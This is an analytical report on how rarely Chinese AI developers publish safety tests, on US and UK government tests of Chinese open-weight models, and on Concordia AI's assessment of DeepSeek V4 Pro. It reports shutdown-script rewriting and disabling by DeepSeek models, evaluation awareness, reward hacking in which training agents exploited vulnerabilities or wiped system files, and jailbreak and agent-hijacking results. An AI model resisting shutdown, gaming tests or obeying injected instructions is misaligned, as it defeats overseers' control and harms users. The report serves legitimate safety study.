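- resistance to jailbreaks
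- privacy
- refusal behaviour
- dangerous capabilities

This definition is generous because a single toxicity score is enough to meet it. It also leaves out most of what matters for third-party evaluation, such as who ran the test, what access they had, and whether a bad result would have delayed the release. Any number of the 31 results, from none to all, could have come from outside testers.

China Economic Review (2026) gives the main totals in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) also reports when the results came out.

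| Published safety results | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| At or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| After launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| **All releases with a matched result** | **31** | **3.6%** |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 857 releases, 31 are in one group, 813 are in the other, and 13 are in neither. The press accounts do not explain these 13. Most likely their developers published something about safety that did not meet the definition, such as a statement that testing had taken place or a score for a whole family of models. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only from 3.6 to 5.1 percent.

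SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date the results for the six releases without a timing. Among the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Even 42 days is a long time for open weights, because a developer cannot recall them.

SecurityLab reports that only four of the nine results available at launch covered behavioural safety, such as how a model responds to harmful requests. Only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities, and the one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of them. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests for all three of cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, according to ПРАЙМ, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such reports.

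### How far to trust the percentage

The 3.6 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The 857 models average about 95 per company, or roughly 17 a year. No company launches that many flagships, so most of the 857 must be smaller versions, specialised models and updates, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which came out just before the count closed. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released nine small variants without separate results would score 10 percent.

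The press accounts do not list the individual releases, so the results cannot be recounted for flagships alone. As a rough illustration, if one release in five was a flagship, or about 171, and all 31 results belonged to flagships, 18 percent of flagships would have any result and 5 percent would have had results at launch. The launch figure would be poor even under these assumptions, which both favour the companies.

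According to SemiAnalysis, 93 percent of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had no published results, barely better than the 94.9 percent for all models. SecurityLab calls reasoning models the fastest-developing group, so this figure also suggests that small releases are not the whole explanation.

The other main limit is that the public record leaves out private tests, as China Economic Review notes. Developers certainly ran some of these, because registration with the CAC requires tests for forbidden content, so they must hold many unpublished results. No such requirement covers weapons or loss of control, and a developer that has published nothing on these risks may well have done no testing for them.

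CAICT's mostly anonymous results do little to fill the gap, because a reader cannot match them to a product.

There is also no matching figure for American developers. They release small models too, and many of their releases probably come without safety results. Comparing the companies' leading models would be fairer.

### What the scorecards found for flagship models

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers nine AI developers, three of them Chinese. It lists what each had published by 3 June about dangerous-capability tests of one flagship model.

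| Developer and model | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests | Outside testers or partners in these entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | UK AI Security Institute, Dyno Therapeutics |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Panoplia Laboratories, others unnamed |
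| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | No details | One capability score | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None |

All five American companies had published tests in both areas, while none of the three Chinese companies had published a risk assessment in either. Counting small models therefore does not fully explain the difference. France's Mistral had also published nothing in either area, so the lack of published testing is not limited to Chinese companies.

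The American tests vary a good deal in depth. For Opus 4.7, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model to help with weapons, and Anthropic also tested versions without the usual refusals. xAI mostly reported scores on standard question sets and did not assign its model a risk level. Meta reported that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

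Whether Zhipu's one entry counts as a safety disclosure depends on the definition. GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, the vulnerability-finding test, about half of what GLM-5.3 later reached. The Future of Life Institute notes the score but says it is "not related to risk assessment", because Zhipu presented it as a measure of ability. A score like this could count as a safety disclosure under SemiAnalysis's definition, which includes dangerous capabilities.

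#### Grades, and differences between the Chinese companies

For risk assessment, a category that includes outside testing, the index gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral get an F. The overall scores for the Chinese companies are 0.88 out of 4.3 for Zhipu, 0.87 for Alibaba and 0.47 for DeepSeek. Reviewers credited Alibaba with openly disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. The index does not grade the other six companies in SemiAnalysis's count, and press accounts of the count do not break it down by company.

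These grades do not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's finding, because both rely mainly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F for DeepSeek could mean that the company ran tests but did not publish them, particularly as it did not return the institute's questionnaire. The outside assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned came out in November, too late to be included in either the index or the count.

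Outside testing of American developers' models is also limited. The index's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

The gap has widened since late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, put Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It reported major gaps in what all five disclosed about risk assessment, but promising signs of improvement at some of them. By the following summer, Meta had published its long report on Muse Spark and risen to fourth place, while Zhipu's and DeepSeek's overall grades had fallen and Alibaba's had stayed the same.

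Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a broader scope that includes subjects such as training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's admission that web pages used to train its V3 model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The assessors still could not tell which data DeepSeek had collected itself and which came from existing datasets. But DeepSeek was evidently willing to publish a detail that invited accusations of copying, so general secrecy does not fully explain why it had published no dangerous-capability tests for V4.

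### Why so little comes out

Neither ПРАЙМ nor China Economic Review reports a reply from any of the nine companies. The closest any of them has come to an explanation is Zhipu's remark to the Future of Life Institute that the field was moving too fast for it to publish its internal safety plan. The remark was about a plan rather than test results, which a company can publish with a date and version number however fast the field moves. Any other explanation has to be inferred from the companies' circumstances.

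#### Nobody requires it

China's binding rules do not require developers to publish assessments of what their models can do. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels. A company that has satisfied the Cyberspace Administration of China may see little reason to explain itself to the public.

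A draft standard from Shanghai would go somewhat further. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, and it calls for detailed evaluation reports with quantitative results. But its tests for these abilities cover only cyberattacks, and the standard would be voluntary.

California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require more disclosure than Chinese law does. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A similar rule in China would probably soon change what Chinese developers publish.

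The Californian law cannot explain the whole difference. It took effect in January 2026, and the three leading American companies were already well ahead on disclosure in the December 2025 index. They may have been preparing for the law, but they had also built up their testing and reporting voluntarily.

#### Official caution

Chinese companies may also fear that the authorities would dislike alarming results. State media sometimes portray warnings about AI risk as a tactic in the competition between China and the United States. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, China Daily described the appeal as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" (Morales, 2026, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). A Chinese developer that announced a dangerous finding might seem to be helping a rival argue for a slowdown.

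But the evidence for official pressure against disclosure is weak. The state openly discusses severe risks. Version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework, from the same month, mentions AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes from a closed test environment. CAICT published its unflattering results for Chinese coding models, and the companies behind the 31 matched results were evidently able to publish them.

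A more recent case also counts against this explanation. In December 2026, MiniMax reported that its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and could attack the company's own infrastructure. The state newspaper Global Times covered this approvingly as an example of responsible disclosure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The authorities may object to particular findings in private, but they do not forbid public discussion of the subject.

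#### Little commercial reward

Companies may publish little safety testing because a safety report takes staff time and can embarrass them, while most customers choose a model for its price and ability. What companies do publish fits this explanation. Zhipu promoted GLM-5.3 with its cybersecurity scores, and Axios reports that on ExploitBench the model trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Zhipu tested. Zhipu also opened a website listing the security flaws its models had found, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

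Scores like these help sell a model, whereas publishing how often it refused to write an attack would mostly give its critics material. MiniMax's findings on M4 are also partly advertising, because they show how capable the model is.

American companies publish more safety testing than Chinese companies, even though they sell to similar customers. Some of their reasons for publishing, such as legal requirements and a reputation for safety to protect, are weaker or absent in China. Chinese companies could gain more from disclosure if they want to sell to foreign banks or governments that ask for safety evidence.

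#### Haste

Competition may also leave too little time to test a model and write up the results before launch. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same technology if he slowed down. He was writing about his own job, not safety reports, but the same pressure applies to anyone who might ask to delay a launch.

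The 16 late results are consistent with haste, since those companies were willing to publish but did not delay the launch to do so first. Haste explains the 813 releases without any disclosure less well, because many of those models had been out for years by September 2026, long enough to publish a result.

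## Chinese responses to foreign tests of Chinese models

Foreign governments can test many Chinese AI models without asking the developers, because the weights are public. CAISI, the US government's testing body, has published at least five such tests since September 2025. There is no known official Chinese reply to any of them, and the companies have said very little. Chinese officials and state media have responded to other American accusations, mainly by arguing that the United States uses security claims to hold back competitors.

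### The DeepSeek test of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that they ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service would not have affected the results.

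There were two main safety findings, both about R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models:

- **Jailbreaking:** When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8 percent.
- **Agent hijacking:** In this kind of attack, someone tries to divert an AI agent from its user's task with malicious instructions, for example by hiding them in an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

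The hijacking figure is only a ratio, so rates of 60 and 5 percent would give the same figure as rates of 6 and 0.5 percent. The jailbreaking figures are easier to interpret, but they cover only misuse through prompts. Attackers can also train the refusals out of any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The evaluation also found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, and that one American model cost 35 percent less to run for similar performance. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

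### Later tests

| Model | Published | What the testers measured | Results on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, political content, adoption | Much weaker than the American models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Capability, political content, adoption | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability, cost | None reported |
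| Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Capability, security, safeguards | Mixed |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capability, safeguards against cyber misuse | Did not stop attempted attacks |

The GLM-5.2 test has the most detailed safeguard results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten exploit development tasks that lacked openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

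CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together a week after its launch, before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

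The UK government's AISI separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### What companies and officials said

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not known to have publicly accepted or disputed any of CAISI's findings. Zhipu did not respond when a reporter asked about tests of GLM-5.2 by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

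The strongest official statements came in September 2026, and they were about a different subject. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another one to copy its abilities. China responded the next day:

- Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations", but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).
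- The commerce ministry said that the United States was politicising a normal technical practice and suppressing competition. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that it threatened countermeasures but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms.
- The spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, Liu Chang, called American accusations of AI theft unfounded and politically motivated in Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026).

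DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the foreign ministry's rejection did not address the allegations against individual companies or the technical account of how they obtained the outputs.

These statements show how Beijing responds to American accusations in general, but are not replies to safety tests. Officials seem to react mainly when penalties are possible. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over copied models. On 27 July, four days after the Kimi K3 test was published, China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reported Beijing's response to such threats.

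State media have applied the same argument to safety. In December 2026, Ma wrote in Global Times that some people "hype so-called safety risks of open-source models", especially Chinese ones. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said in the article that such talk uses security as a tool. The article was directly criticising a comment by Anthropic's chief executive about pausing AI development, not a test. It also accepted that people should take AI safety risks seriously and quoted an American university executive who favoured cooperation on model testing.

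A company may have good reasons not to respond to a foreign test of its model. A detailed reply would draw attention to the findings, and in China it might look like accepting an American agency's authority to judge the model. But not responding leaves the tester's account unchallenged. DeepSeek, for example, could have published results for its own service with all filters on, which would have shown whether ordinary users faced the same risk.

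### Whether the tests serve to block competitors

There is good evidence that CAISI's work on Chinese models has a competitive purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek, its mandate included assessing international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the body's tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

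US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek test showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the test would build support for a law banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Some of the measures also have little to do with safety. A model's price and download numbers matter to its competitors but do not make it unsafe. The political measure is relevant to users who want accurate answers, though it covers only one government's narratives. The tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro reported no safeguard results, although both measured cyber capability, which is relevant to safety.

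The safeguard comparison in the GLM-5.2 test also favours American models. CAISI tested those models with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them, but tested GLM-5.2 without added filters. This choice is reasonable because anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave filters out, but part of the difference comes from comparing a filtered service with an unfiltered model. CAISI warns that tests of Zhipu's own service might give different results.

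There is also substantial evidence that CAISI's tests are not simply a campaign to discredit Chinese models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used Zhipu's recommended settings and reproduced some of the company's own scores to check for errors. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and praised its resistance to hijacking. It also found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English.

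CAISI was also more cautious than Lutnick about the first DeepSeek test. According to MeriTalk, it said that including a model was not a claim that the model was better than any other, and that its measurements had "methodological limitations".

CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also found weak resistance to attack prompts, the main safety concern, in its 2025 tests of Chinese coding models. It used different models and prompts, so its results do not confirm CAISI's 94 percent figure, but they make it hard to argue that the United States made up the concern.

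The political argument explains much about why CAISI tests Chinese models and what it measures, but it does not refute the safeguard results. Because the models are public, Chinese researchers could repeat the work with public benchmarks and publish any errors they found, though they could not fully check the results from CAISI's private benchmarks.

### Cooperation and corrections

In its five published accounts, CAISI mentions no help from the Chinese developers and no flaws that they later corrected. CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommended for mathematics tests, but Zhipu had published it for anyone to use.

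GLM-5.3 is the closest example of a Chinese developer possibly correcting problems found in a foreign test. Zhipu announced it four weeks after CAISI published its criticism of GLM-5.2, and delayed releasing the weights to do more safety work. The earlier findings were relevant because both models have the same base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But Zhipu attributed the delay to the new model's hacking ability, and there is no evidence that CAISI's test influenced the decision.

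*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* names eight red-teaming partners, all Chinese, which does not suggest that Zhipu is opening up to foreign testers. DeepSeek also chose a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, when it commissioned an evaluation of V4 Pro.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the British-American test. The testers had found that the model's safeguards allowed cyber misuse, but also that it was well behind the best American models. Moonshot may have considered both findings and decided to go ahead, or it may have ignored the test.

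### What a developer can still withhold

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot prevent a test by refusing to cooperate. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and ran it on its own servers. Zhipu therefore could not limit the number of questions, see what the testers were asking or block their account. It also had no say over the publication of the results.

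CAISI did not fully use this access, because it left the model's trained refusals in place. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

A developer has much more control over testing before it releases a model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability was less certain than for other models because it came from a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were available, which would be too late for a bad result to stop the release.

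American developers have given CAISI non-public versions of closed models such as GPT-5.5, with the system-level filters disabled, for its capability tests. A Chinese developer could give a foreign tester similar access to a model before release.

Uninvited testers also cannot examine the training process or models that a company uses only internally. For example, the public learned of the attack capabilities of MiniMax's M4 because the company reported them. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to selected research institutions in China. A foreign tester with only the public version might underestimate what the company's own version can do.

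### The six questions

| Question | CAISI's tests of released weights | The joint test of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A US government body | The British and American government bodies |
| Who chooses and pays? | The US government; the developer has no say | The testers' governments; no role for Moonshot reported |
| At what stage? | After release | After launch, but before the planned release of the weights |
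| With what access? | Full weights, though CAISI left trained refusals in place | A hosted model, which limited the choice of tests |
| Who decides on publication? | The US side | The British and American sides |
| What follows from a bad result? | No power over the Chinese developer; possible pressure for restrictions in the United States | No power to stop the release; Moonshot published the weights |

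## DeepSeek's commissioned outside evaluation of V4 Pro

Until late 2026, DeepSeek had published very little about whether its models could cause large-scale harm. On 26 November, Concordia AI released an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had paid for the assessment under terms that gave it no say over the findings. Concordia judged the model less capable of serious harm than its strongest rivals. However, the model's safeguards performed poorly under deliberate attack, and in some tests it interfered with attempts to shut it down.

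### DeepSeek's earlier practice

In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated the frontier risks of its models. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* describes this as an internal assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability". DeepSeek published no results, and the scope and timing of the work are unclear. Chinese officials often use "social stability" when discussing politics, so part of the evaluation may have dealt with forbidden content rather than weapons or loss of control.

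Shanghai AI Laboratory had recently warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, and it highlighted two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1-0528, in its research. DeepSeek kept its findings private, so outsiders could not compare them with the laboratory's.

Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, attributed the secrecy to the different incentives of Chinese and American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, she said, whereas in China a model with known risks struggles to win over regulators and investors. If she is right, DeepSeek changed course at a surprising time, because by September 2026 it had begun preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. It may have concluded that investors would welcome an outside opinion on its risks, but it has not explained its decision.

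DeepSeek's technical papers have been more open about problems in training. Its report on V4.1-Flash, a smaller model released in September 2026, describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, agents in training occasionally used newly published software vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments. This disclosure does not show how much the finished model could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute had found no published dangerous-capability tests for V4 by June 2026.

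### The terms and the tests

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the official version of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released with open weights on 13 August. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek and Concordia agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. Stan (2026) adds in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. This account of the terms comes from Concordia, and DeepSeek did not respond when the South China Morning Post asked for comment.

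Concordia had black-box access through an API, the interface by which programs send requests to a hosted model. It tested five areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological risks
- chemical risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It also tested how well the model's safeguards withstood attacks. The testers ran the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with four others: the April preview of V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

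The results without guardrails matter because DeepSeek does not control every service that runs V4 Pro. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, for example, describes a trial service that offers the model under NVIDIA's own terms and states that NVIDIA did not develop the model. Customers of that service get only the filters NVIDIA chooses to add.

Concordia combined standard question sets with red-teaming. To identify problems that could have distorted the scores, it checked whether the model might have seen benchmark questions during training, which would inflate its results, and searched the logs for cases where the model had refused a capability task.

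### What Concordia found

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model. Concordia was most concerned about misuse in cyberattacks and biology.

| Area | What the model can do | Limits and remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities | Cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
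| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences | These skills serve medicine as well as weapons, so a high score does not prove harmful use |
| Chemical risks | Has substantial knowledge of chemistry | Not the strongest of the tested models in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
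| Harmful manipulation | Attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than the April version's | Avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more than before, but clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods | Interfered with shutdown in a substantial share of tests |

The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Someone who downloads the weights and runs an agent without guardrails should expect a rate closer to 40 percent.

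When testers used jailbreaks adapted to the model's responses, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia found V4 Pro substantially safer than its April predecessor. With guardrails on, it performed as well as or better on safety than the comparable open-weight models tested. DeepSeek can reasonably take credit for both results, although the second depends on filters.

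#### Less capable is not the same as safe

V4 Pro's ranking below the state of the art is only partly reassuring. An attacker who wants the most capable open model can download GLM-5.3, which completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, so V4 Pro may add little to what attackers can already do. However, the best models had become very capable by late 2026, and a somewhat weaker model can still be dangerous. CAISI put the April version about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. Neo Research, a Singapore testing laboratory, estimated that its cyber capabilities were three to six months behind those of Anthropic's Mythos.

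Concordia drew a similar distinction, warning that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky once people are using it. A moderately capable model that readily helps attackers can do more damage than a stronger one that reliably refuses. V4 Pro's large drop under attack is therefore more worrying than its capability scores.

#### What the shutdown result means

A model may edit a shutdown script simply to finish a task that the script would interrupt, without any wish to survive. A separate test by the Chinese group Fangcun AI supports this explanation for a later DeepSeek model, which disabled its shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent.

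How operators should respond depends partly on the cause. If a clear instruction nearly solves the problem, they can include one. But they have to know they need it, and an agent that works for hours on someone's computer shouldn't need special instructions to accept being switched off.

### Evaluation awareness

On two standard benchmarks, Concordia frequently saw evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised it was in a test. One benchmark covers shutdown resistance and the other covers "agentic misalignment", or harmful behaviour by AI agents pursuing a goal. Concordia therefore advises care in interpreting the results of both, including the shutdown figure.

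The 40 percent figure could be too low or too high. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, in which case the true rate of interference would be higher. It might also treat the scenario as fiction in which nothing is at stake, in which case the true rate would be lower. The figure is good evidence that V4 Pro can rewrite a shutdown script and sometimes does, but a poor estimate of how often it would do so in real work.

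The problem had grown quickly among Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found a rise from almost no evaluation awareness to levels approaching those of American models within a few months. Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional scenarios where something threatens their goals or their continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores:

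| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| Zhipu's GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low test-awareness score to weaker reasoning, so the score did not reflect well on the model. They published in June, before the August version existed. Concordia observed that the August version often recognised tests, which would fit a rise in awareness since June, but the two organisations may have measured awareness differently.

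Press accounts disagree about what these percentages mean. The Next Web writes that the models recognised the test and adjusted their answers. Chow describes the finding as one about recognition, with deliberate gaming a possible consequence in the view of Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder. Chow's version is safer because a model can note in its reasoning that a scenario looks invented and still behave as it otherwise would have.

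Evaluation awareness affects tests by developers and regulators as much as tests by outsiders. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, or compare cases where a model mentions being tested with cases where it does not, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. With open weights, researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, which Concordia's black-box tests could not examine.

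Concordia also found that V4 Pro sometimes tried to avoid solving a problem by searching for the answer or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. Few usable shortcuts existed, so this probably had little effect on the scores. But the behavior resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek reported for V4.1-Flash, and an agent with access to real systems could do some harm this way.

### How far the arrangement can be trusted

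#### Payment

DeepSeek chose and paid the organisation that evaluated its model, but the fixed fee and DeepSeek's lack of a veto are stronger protections than many outside evaluations have.

They do not address Concordia's interest in future work. Concordia offers consulting on AI safety, and the leading Chinese developers are obvious clients. It published its open-weight risk framework with Zhipu in the same month that it compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with DeepSeek's model. Its ties to DeepSeek have also become closer. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

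The assessment's content is some evidence against favouritism. Concordia prominently reported the shutdown figure and the large drop under attack, neither of which helps sell the model. Testers not funded by DeepSeek found similar weaknesses.

Concordia cites its selection by the European AI Office as one of 20 organisations invited to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The criteria included experience in evaluating general-purpose models, so the selection is some evidence of Concordia's qualifications, but it does not establish its independence.

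#### Timing

The assessment appeared 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the weights, too late to affect the release. The delay was long even for a Chinese developer, since the median among the delayed results in SemiAnalysis's count was six weeks.

When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September, it announced that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. If it kept to this plan, most of its own customers had gone ten weeks without using V4 Pro when the assessment came out.

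In DeepSeek's own tests, the newer V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 on CyberGym, the vulnerability-finding test on which GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5. V4.1-Flash may therefore be at or near the front in the area that worried Concordia most, and V4 Pro's lower ranking may not apply to it.

The evaluation is still useful because anyone can go on using the August weights for years. Companies that host them can now see how much difference filters make, and DeepSeek can use the results when it trains its next model. But the same tests in July would have given DeepSeek a chance to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights.

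#### Access

Concordia based its conclusions about V4 Pro on black-box API tests. Its companion framework with Zhipu, however, calls for giving auditors full access and for testing models after harmful fine-tuning before releasing their weights. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, is an author of both the framework and the assessment.

Tests without guardrails do not fill this gap, because the trained refusals stay in place. Jailbreaks get around some of them, and the large drop in safety scores suggests that the refusals are not hard to overcome.

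Concordia probably left out fine-tuning for reasons of time, cost or scope, since anyone can download V4 Pro and fine-tune it without DeepSeek's permission. Black-box testing also makes it easier to compare V4 Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, because an API gives a tester much the same view of both. Concordia calls its work an evaluation, not an audit, so it did not claim to meet the framework's standard for audits. Its results are best read as a minimum estimate of what a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

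### Tests that DeepSeek did not commission

A month before Concordia's assessment, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had tested a newer DeepSeek model on its own initiative. Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University. It tested V4.1 Flash-1017, an updated version of V4.1-Flash, and Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the results on 27 October.

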